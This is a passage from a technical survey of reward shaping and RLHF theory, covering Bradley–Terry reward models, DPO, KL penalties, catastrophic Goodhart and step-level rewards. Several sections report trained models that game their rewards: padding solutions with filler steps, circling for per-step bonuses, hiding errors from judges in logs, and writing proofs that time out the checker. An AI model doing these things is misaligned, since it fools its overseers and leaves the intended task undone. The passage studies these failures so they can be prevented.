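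This ambiguity resembles S′-redistribution, which also changes rewards by amounts that average to zero. S′-redistribution is harmless because it averages over chance events that the agent can't influence once it has chosen an action. Here the average is over the judge's uncertainty about what the agent chose to do, so the agent can always pick the option that the wrong return function overvalues. Lang and colleagues make a similar contrast with potential-based shaping, which also leaves the reward uncertain but shifts all returns equally.

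In the NumPy example, the judge can't distinguish a silent success from stopping after Python, but there is no ambiguity about the returns. Each return is a sum of rewards for states, and the returns of the runs with unambiguous logs together determine the return of the run where the assistant stops. The program can then work out the return of a silent success from the judge's estimate for the ambiguous log.

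Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it, which gives a bound on regret. If some ambiguity remains, the regret can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the judge's choices lead to worse behaviour than maximising apparent return would.

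They compared standard RLHF with a version that knows the simulated judge's beliefs.

| Example | Chance of success | Judge's belief when the log is silent | Standard RLHF learns to | RLHF with known beliefs learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Try with normal logging | Stop (best) |
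| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of success | Stop | Use default logging (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of success | Use detailed logging | Use default logging (best) |

The version that was given the beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the choices there don't rule out return functions that favour other policies.

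Applying this to real judges would be difficult because their beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what judges expect about the features they care about. Another option is to give judges the full record for some comparisons, which takes more work but removes the uncertainty in those cases. Judges could also question the agent about what it did, but this helps only if its answers are truthful, and no known method guarantees that. The model also assumes that the agent affects the log only through the state of the computer. An agent that writes its own reports or tampers with the feedback directly could raise its apparent return in other ways.

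## Reward models learned from human preferences

Even if judges see everything an agent does, a program has to infer a reward function from their choices between pairs of behaviours. The agent then optimises whatever the program inferred. This is harmless if every reward function that fits the choices leads to the same behaviour, which depends on how the judges choose, how strongly training favours high rewards, and how much data there is.

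### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure for language models. The model writes two responses to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. The usual model of such choices, which the previous section applied to whole runs, is called the Bradley–Terry model. If each response y has a reward r(x, y), people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

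σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

An output with a lead of 1 therefore wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95 per cent. The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This loss is 0.05 if the network gives the winner a lead of 3, and 3.05 if it gives the loser that lead.

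The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the version that training started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π writes. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

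### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In their 2023 paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward an observer could recover from infinitely many comparisons. If the judge makes mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the noise level is known, the observer can infer all differences in return from the judge's choices. When the judge compares pieces of behaviour of any length, these differences determine the reward of every possible step, because they include the difference between a single step and an empty piece, whose return is zero. When the judge compares only complete runs, the true reward may still differ from the inferred one by potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, or at steps that no run reaches. Neither difference changes how policies rank from the usual start.

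A judge who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who sometimes does, because they always pick the better run, whether it is slightly or far better. The observer therefore learns only a ranking.

Ranking outcomes correctly is not enough to preserve the intended objective when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost, and these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. A van always delivers late, so it is worth 6. A motorbike has an even chance of delivering on time or losing the parcel, so it is worth 5 on average and the van is better. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 rank the outcomes in the same order, but they make the motorbike better, by 5 to 4.

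A noisy judge's choices would reveal the difference. If the judge picks the better outcome with probability σ(0.2d), where d is the difference in value, on-time delivery beats late delivery 69 per cent of the time and late delivery beats loss 77 per cent of the time. With values of 10, 4 and 0, the two percentages would be reversed. The observer could also ask an error-free judge to compare lotteries. This judge would be indifferent between a late parcel and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of on-time delivery and a 40 per cent chance of loss, which puts "late" at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of lotteries leave the same two uncertainties about the reward as noisy comparisons of complete runs, and also leave its scale undetermined.

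Skalse and colleagues stress that the result for noisy judges depends on the exact form of the noise and on repeating each comparison many times. Real data contain less information than this, because a single label shows only which response won. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that reward models still learn something about how strong preferences are, partly because neural networks interpolate between similar pairs.

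Noise levels may also differ between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats each response's reward as uncertain, with its own mean and standard deviation. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine them. Also asking how likely each response's reward is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds does determine them. If a reward has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding 0 and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

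*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that pooling different people's choices also loses information. Suppose 70 per cent of judges prefer response A to response B by 1, and the rest prefer B by 4. B is better by 0.5 on average, but A wins 52 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A 0.07 higher than B, as it would if every judge slightly preferred A. Without a KL penalty, training then selects A, the response with the highest average win rate (the Borda winner).

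### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula. The objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

summed over all responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is a positive weight for each response. Dividing these weights by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

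π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β).

The table applies this formula with β = 1 to a prompt with three possible responses.

| Policy | Rewards for A, B and C | A | B | C |
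|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum for the original reward | 0, 1, 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Optimum after adding 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Optimum after doubling | 0, 2, 4 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Optimum after applying σ | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 43% | 32% | 25% |

Adding 5 to every reward multiplies every weight by e⁵, which cancels after division by the normalizing constant Z. Each prompt has its own Z, so a developer can add any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward without changing the optimum. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping. The prompt is the starting state and has potential −f(x), while the finished response has potential zero.

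Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Applying the sigmoid σ to the reward keeps the responses in the same order but shrinks the gaps between their rewards, so the optimum stays closer to the reference model. The sizes of these gaps matter because the penalty makes the optimum spread its probability over several responses. Without the penalty, a ranking of responses would be enough to find the best one, because no chance event follows the model's choice of text.

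Some monotone transformations amount to a different goal. A developer who plans to draw k responses and keep the best one might train for the expected reward of that best response, an objective called max@k. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with a KL penalty, this objective has the same optimum as ordinary training on a transformed reward. At reward r, the transformation's slope is k times the probability that k − 1 other responses drawn from the optimal policy all score below r. For k = 2, the slope rises from about 0 for the worst responses to 1 at the median and almost 2 for the best, so differences between good responses count most.

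### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. So under the Bradley–Terry model, the part of the reward that comparisons can't determine doesn't affect the optimal policy.

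Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this fact to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. A developer can therefore substitute the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the table, the optimal policy for the original reward gives A, B and C implied rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, each 1.03 less than the original 0, 1 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues proved that under mild assumptions every equivalence class contains a reward with the form of the first term, so DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

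A learned term that depends on the response usually falls outside this guarantee. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds such a term and presents it as potential-based, with a potential for every partial response. Without discounting, the term sums to the potential of the finished response minus that of the prompt. The finished response's potential can vary, so the term can change the optimum, as a nonzero potential at the end of an episode does. Chu also trains the term to score preferred responses above rejected ones, which a function of the prompt alone could not do. The method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent, but the altered objective may account for some of the gain.

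### Low average error, high regret

With finite data, the reward model will be wrong about some responses. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error on the training distribution does not ensure low regret, and that similar problems persist with penalties such as KL divergence.

For example, suppose that all ordinary responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0.9, and one harmful response has a true reward of 0. The harmful response makes up one in 10,000 training responses. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the harmful one a reward of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always writes the harmful response, for the largest possible regret of 0.9. Requiring a smaller error doesn't help, because if the harmful response were rarer,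 the error would be within the new limit and the regret would be the same.

If the reference model writes the harmful response equally rarely, a KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The optimal policy raises the probability of the harmful response from 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent with β = 0.1, and to 69 per cent with β = 0.01.

A bound becomes possible if the policy's responses stay close to the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1,

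|learned objective − true objective| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error).

Like Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, this bound uses χ² and is proved with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but here χ² compares the policy's responses with the training data. In the example, the policy that always writes the harmful response has a first factor of 100 and a second factor of 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy. With β = 0.1, the first factor is barely above 1, so the error is at most about 0.01.

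The bound requires that the policy write only responses that could occur in the training data. It also depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, which comparisons don't directly measure. Bounding regret requires applying the bound twice, to the learned policy, whose reward the model may overestimate, and to the best policy, whose reward it may underestimate.

If reward estimates are pessimistic, the data don't need to cover the learned policy. Pessimistic estimates are almost certainly no higher than the true rewards, so they almost certainly don't make the learned policy look better than it is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this idea in a variant of DPO whose regret bound depends only on the estimation error and on how well the data cover the best policy.

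Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how pessimistic to be. If the reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number, they replace it with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

A response that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 then counts as 0.49 at β = 10 but only 0.07 at β = 0.1. The formula approaches the average for large β and the worst case for small β. Developers had already used both rules to combine several reward models. The formula can't correct a mistake that the reward model is confident about, like the one in the example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still counts the conditions for safely optimising a learned reward among the most important open problems.

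### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are too common. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

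This policy raises the probability of a reward above some threshold t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward for any t. The table shows the penalty for this change when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (not heavy-tailed).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
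| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the KL divergence negligible by seeking ever rarer and larger rewards. If V is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is this small, so the extra reward is almost all error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for π* also no longer defines a policy, because Z is infinite.

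If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy instead grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This result depends on independence. Suppose errors are large for responses of middling quality and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest learned rewards then come mostly from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for high learned reward does not improve quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

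Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would score extremely well. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text one per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in average reward. They did not search all possible texts. They also caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, which could explain why reward models with light tails still lead to overoptimisation. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

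In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at the lower threshold and 18.4 at the higher one, so seeking rarer rewards now increases the divergence instead of reducing it. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1.

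Neither limit corrects the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge for this reason, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses gradient regularization to steer training towards policies where the reward model tends to be more accurate, and reports better results than with a KL penalty.

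### Bending the reward on purpose

A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can misstate the goal. If a stock-trading agent is rewarded for clipped profits, for example, its reward stops changing once gains or losses pass the clipping limits.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately accept such a change in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains the model on σ(r − r_ref), where r is the reward model's score for the new response and r_ref is its score for the reference model's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the new response. They average over ten reference responses by default, but using one worked about as well.

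Subtracting a fixed r_ref would not change the objective, because r_ref depends only on the prompt, but applying the sigmoid does. Suppose a steady policy always scores 2 points above the reference response, while an erratic one scores 0 or 6 points above it with equal probability. The erratic policy has a higher average lead (3 versus 2), but PAR gives it a lower average reward (0.75 versus 0.88). This is because raising the lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.02. Fu and colleagues want this effect because they distrust very high scores. In their experiments, the predicted preference matched an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

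PAR does not change which response to a prompt scores highest, so with no KL penalty a perfect optimiser would still choose a response that exploits the reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, keeping the reward between 0 and 1 means that the optimal policy can multiply any response's probability by at most e^(1/β), but this limit is e²⁰⁰ at the β = 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments. PAR therefore probably helps by changing how training proceeds, not by making the optimum safe. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that very large rewards destabilise the critic, the network that estimates future rewards in PPO.

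They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and compared it with the starting model. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for response length, after one pass through the data.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
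| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits move with the running average, so they can rise along with inflated rewards. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear apart from updates to those two values, so in theory it acts much like changing the strength of the KL penalty. It still achieved most of PAR's gain, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while PAR's remained high.

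PAR's benefit varied between models and algorithms. When Fu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-9B with PPO on the unchanged reward, its win rate fell to zero, whereas training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. With GRPO, which has no critic, PAR raised the final win rate of Llama3.1-8B from about 52 to 62 per cent, but DPO reached 74 per cent. PAR did little to improve the best version of a model found during training. Its main practical advantage was that good performance lasted longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

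## Step-level rewards for language models, and potentials that models write

The reward models in the previous section score finished responses. If a language model writes a long solution to a math problem, one score at the end gives little information about which steps were good. Developers therefore also reward individual steps, and the theory of shaping and redistribution gives the conditions under which this preserves the intended objective.

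### Text generation as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formulation of reinforcement learning for language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), which the program appends to the text. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The discount factor is usually 1, and the model usually receives a reward only at the end.

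Two features of this process make shaping simpler. The state contains the whole history, so a potential can depend on anything in the text, including its length. The model's choice of token also fully determines the next state, so S′-redistribution has nothing to change. As in other tasks that end, shaping is safe if every finished text has a potential of zero.

### Why a score for every step rewards padding

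A process reward model is a network that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the latest step of a partial solution is correct. The simplest way to use it is to add up its scores. But no score is negative, so even a useless extra step almost always raises the total.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the sum of these scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" without doing any mathematics, then continued with steps that were a single word or an emoji. The late steps shown in the paper scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the solution's total return was 146.42.

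Gao and colleagues tried two corrections:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones earn a penalty.
- **Delta** gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns only the reward for a correct answer, and the step before it keeps its full score.

The table compares these with potential-based shaping, which gives each step its score minus the previous step's score and subtracts the last score at the end. In this example, each real step scores 0.9, each filler step scores 0.5, and Clip's threshold is 0.8. A correct answer earns 5, the weight Gao and colleagues used. The process reward model's scores don't reflect the error in the wrong solutions.

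| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip | Delta | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 steps | 8.6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Correct, 4 steps and 20 filler steps | 18.6 | −1 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Wrong, 4 steps | 3.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4 steps and 20 filler steps | 13.6 | −6 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one. Clip removes the reward for padding but penalises every low-scoring step, so a correct solution that needs many such steps can score lower than a short wrong one.

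Delta also removes the reward for padding, but it is not quite potential-based, because the total still includes the first step's score, which depends on what the model writes. The order of subtraction also matters, because PPO evaluates a step by the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, so raising a step's score from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points. In the potential-based version, the shaping rewards from a step onwards add up to minus the previous step's score, which the model can no longer change.

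The next table gives the share of problems the model solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely token.

| Reward used in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Plus normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
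| Plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The corrections prevented the collapse, but the best combination gained less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues found similar benefits in most of their tests on larger and more specialised models. They also tested a constant penalty per step on artificially padded solutions. The penalised reward could still favour padding, as expected when filler scores more than the penalty.

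*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which trained models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or used extremely few, without answering more accurately. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists further failures, including correct answers reached through incorrect logic. Differencing can't fix that failure if the underlying reward depends only on the final answer.

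### Dividing one score among the tokens

A developer who has only a reward model for finished responses can give the language model earlier feedback by dividing the final score among the tokens. *RED* (2024) runs the reward model on each partial response and credits each token with the change in score when it is added. The credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so the ranking of policies doesn't change even if the scores for partial responses are inaccurate.

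*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal summary of the text. The method averages these weights over the last layer, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token the corresponding share of the final score. It can also leave part of the score at the end of the response. Either way, the rewards add up to the original score.

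Chan and colleagues prove that their method preserves the optimum by treating it as potential-based shaping. Their potential for a partial response is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. But this potential depends on how the response ends, so one partial response can have many potentials, while the shaping theorem requires one potential per state. The method still preserves the optimum because each response's total reward is unchanged, so the return-equivalence theorem behind RUDDER applies.

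That theorem compares whole responses, while PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the model is choosing the last word of a response. Word A would give the response a score of 10 and word B a score of 8, but the reward model puts a tenth of its attention on A and half on B. A then gets a reward of 1 and B a reward of 4, and the rest of each score goes to earlier words. PPO would favour B, although the response ending in A has the higher total.

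Chan and colleagues' method worked well in their experiments despite this problem. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the method matched the highest reward from ordinary training in less than half as many steps. In a dialogue task, an automatic judge preferred its responses 69 per cent of the time. Ordinary training often became unstable on long reviews, but even dividing the score equally among all tokens prevented this. Part of the benefit therefore comes from spreading the reward out, not from identifying the important words.

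### What survives in training pipelines

Many developers now train language models with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the answer. Exact potential-based shaping adds the same total to every answer in the group, so subtracting the average removes it. Any shaping that changes these normalized whole-answer rewards is therefore not exact.

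Normalising the reward for each step separately makes an answer's total reward depend on its length, even if the original rewards cancelled. Subtracting an average of m from every step lowers the total of an n-step answer by nm.

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They had the model answer before and after using this tool. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. The model can't raise this reward by writing its final answer early, because that raises both scores equally.

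In a comparison run, Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference. Training accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO, which they attribute to the model writing its answer early to raise both scores. On five benchmarks, the version with differences averaged 72.0 per cent and the version with sums averaged 67.5 per cent.

The difference is still not a complete shaping reward, because the program never subtracts the last potential. So a model earns more if it is wrong before using the tool and right afterwards than if it is right both times. Suppose all eight answers in a group use the tool and end up correct, but two were wrong beforehand. The rewards for the final answer are then equal and cancel. The tool rewards are 2 for those two answers and 0 for the other six, which GRPO normalises to 1.73 and −0.58. Feng and colleagues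 give the tool reward a weight of only 0.15, but here it is the only training signal, and it discourages reasoning that had already solved the problem.

Feng and colleagues present shaping theory as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the whole method, because of the group normalisation and because the model's early answer only approximates the value of the state. The second reason would not matter in exact shaping, which works with any potential. Using the model being trained to supply the potential isn't a problem in itself either, because both scores within one answer come from the same version of the model and could cancel. But the potential changes with each update, and as with other potentials based on a learner's own estimates, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training converges.

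*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gets more reliable step-level feedback from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs and reports which steps contain errors. In a correct proof, every step earns 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error earn −0.05 and all later ones earn −0.1.

Kim and Yun show that one can write the rewards in any single proof as differences of a potential, by setting the potential to zero at the end and working backwards. However, the starting potential then depends on the proof. It is −10 for a correct ten-step proof and −20 for a correct twenty-step proof, although both start from the same theorem. Invariance requires the same starting potential for both. Kim and Yun say that they claim no formal guarantee of optimality.

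The method also avoids adding up the step rewards, because a sum would favour longer correct proofs. It subtracts the group's success rate from each step's reward and applies the result only to the first token of that step. With 64 attempts per theorem, the trained model proved 59.2 per cent of the theorems in MiniF2F, a standard test set, compared with 57.9 per cent for a model rewarded only for complete proofs. On a second test set, ProofNet, both models proved 19.0 per cent. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. In one failed proof, the model wrote out many unhelpful special cases of an equation, and Lean accepted them all.

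A text that is cut off at the length limit needs a final potential of zero too, or a model can keep its last potential by writing until it reaches the limit. A time limit on the judge can also reward the wrong behavior. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and give any proof it hasn't finished checking a reward of zero for the outcome and for every step. Since steps in other failed proofs earn negative rewards, a model that can't find a valid proof earns a slightly higher reward by writing an attempt that takes too long to check.

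### Potentials from language and vision models

Language and vision models can also supply hints for other agents, such as robots. If the training program uses a model's scores as a potential, wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model compared pairs of images and judged which was closer to a goal such as opening a window. A second network learned a potential from these judgements. Across the seven tasks, 48 to 75 per cent of the judgements were correct, and on two tasks they were no better than chance. One of the two vision-language models chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever order the images were in.

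The potential still sped up learning on all five tasks in the main comparison. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the learned scores directly to the task reward, the scores helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, where agents could settle on worse policies.

They also replaced the vision model with artificial judgements of known accuracy on a door-opening task. Agents learned faster when the judgements were more accurate. Mostly wrong judgements tended to slow agents down early on, but even agents given only wrong judgements learned to open the door. Those agents ended up ahead of agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

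In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They prove that using this score as a potential preserves the optimal policies, and check the result on a task with three states. The second move forward gives a reward of 1, and each step spent staying at the start gives a reward of −0.1. The best policy stays the same under all four potentials they try, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards.

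Two details of the method fall outside the theorem. One is that the final state must have kept its potential instead of having it set to zero. In the check, a potential of 1 everywhere changed the best policy's value from 0.9 to 0.71, but with a terminal potential of zero the value would have been −0.1. Keeping the potential did no harm in the four cases. However, with a potential of −20 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 20 = −15.3 and staying forever would be worth −1, so the agent would do better by never finishing.

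The other problem arises when the subgoal changes. The program scores the agent's arrival in a state under the old subgoal but its departure under the new one. An agent that picks up a key might gain 1 for "get the key" and then lose nothing when it leaves that state, because its score for "open the door" is still 0. If it drops the key and the language model sets the first subgoal again, the agent can repeat the gain. Scoring the arrival under the new subgoal would make the arrival and departure scores cancel again.

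### Reward programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program that computes an added reward directly. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that such rewards do not guarantee invariance, because they need not be differences of a potential. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward programs for agents in small grid worlds and trained the agents with PPO. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for five of the nine grid tasks.

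| Task | No added reward | Program written once | Program revised after test runs | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey, 5-by-5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The programs helped most where agents rarely succeeded without them, but they made results worse on three tasks. Their results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points on the larger DoorKey grid.

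One program for that grid gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, walking forever earns a discounted total of up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, more than the reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In the other common failure, the language model wrote programs that did not match the environment, for example by using the wrong number for an action. A complete description of the environment prevented such errors in later tests.

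Some of the drops in success rate in the table could reflect slower learning rather than a change in the best policy, because training lasted only 3,000 episodes. Even an exact potential can slow learning. The circling agent is clearer evidence that the best policy changed, because circling earned more under the altered reward than completing the task did.

To revise a program, Wang and colleagues briefly trained an agent, then gave the language model the results and a warning about any likely failure. For example, a high reward with a low success rate triggered a warning about reward flooding. The revision prompts also contained general advice about common mistakes, so the large gains in the table do not come from this feedback alone. When the first prompt included the same advice, the benefit of revision varied between tasks and language models, and none of six comparisons was statistically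 significant after correction for multiple tests.

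## Changing what actions do

A designer can also leave the reward formula alone and change what the agent's actions lead to. On the six-square floor, a small bonus steered the robot around the wet top-middle square, but the designer could have put a barrier around that square instead. Changes like this affect which runs are possible and how likely each one is, so a policy's return can change even though the reward formula stays the same.

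### Changes that keep the best behaviour

The barrier removes the moves into the wet square. A policy that never used those moves produces the same runs with the same probabilities, so its return doesn't change. These policies therefore keep their ranking. If one of them was already optimal, it remains optimal, and any other policy that is now optimal was optimal before too.

Leaving at least one optimal action in every state guarantees this for every starting point. The barrier doesn't meet that condition, because it blocks the only optimal move from the top-left square, which led into the wet square. The best return from the top-left square falls from 9 to 7.29, since the robot now has to go back the long way round. Its best return from its usual corner is still 8.1, because it can still go right, right and up.

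If the designer changes the result of a suboptimal action instead of removing it, they can check the change against the old values. The change is safe as long as

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] < V*(s),

where the average uses the new dynamics. V* then still solves the Bellman equation, so the same actions are optimal. Suppose someone waxes the starting corner, and a push against the wall now sends the robot sliding to a square next to the goal. The push is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8.1, so it becomes the best first move.

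Changing states that no policy can reach is also safe, because they never appear in a run from the usual start. In the office with the locked cellar, the designer can safely rearrange the cellar but not unlock its door. The condition must hold for every policy, including bad ones, because improving a state that a bad policy can reach may make that policy the best one.

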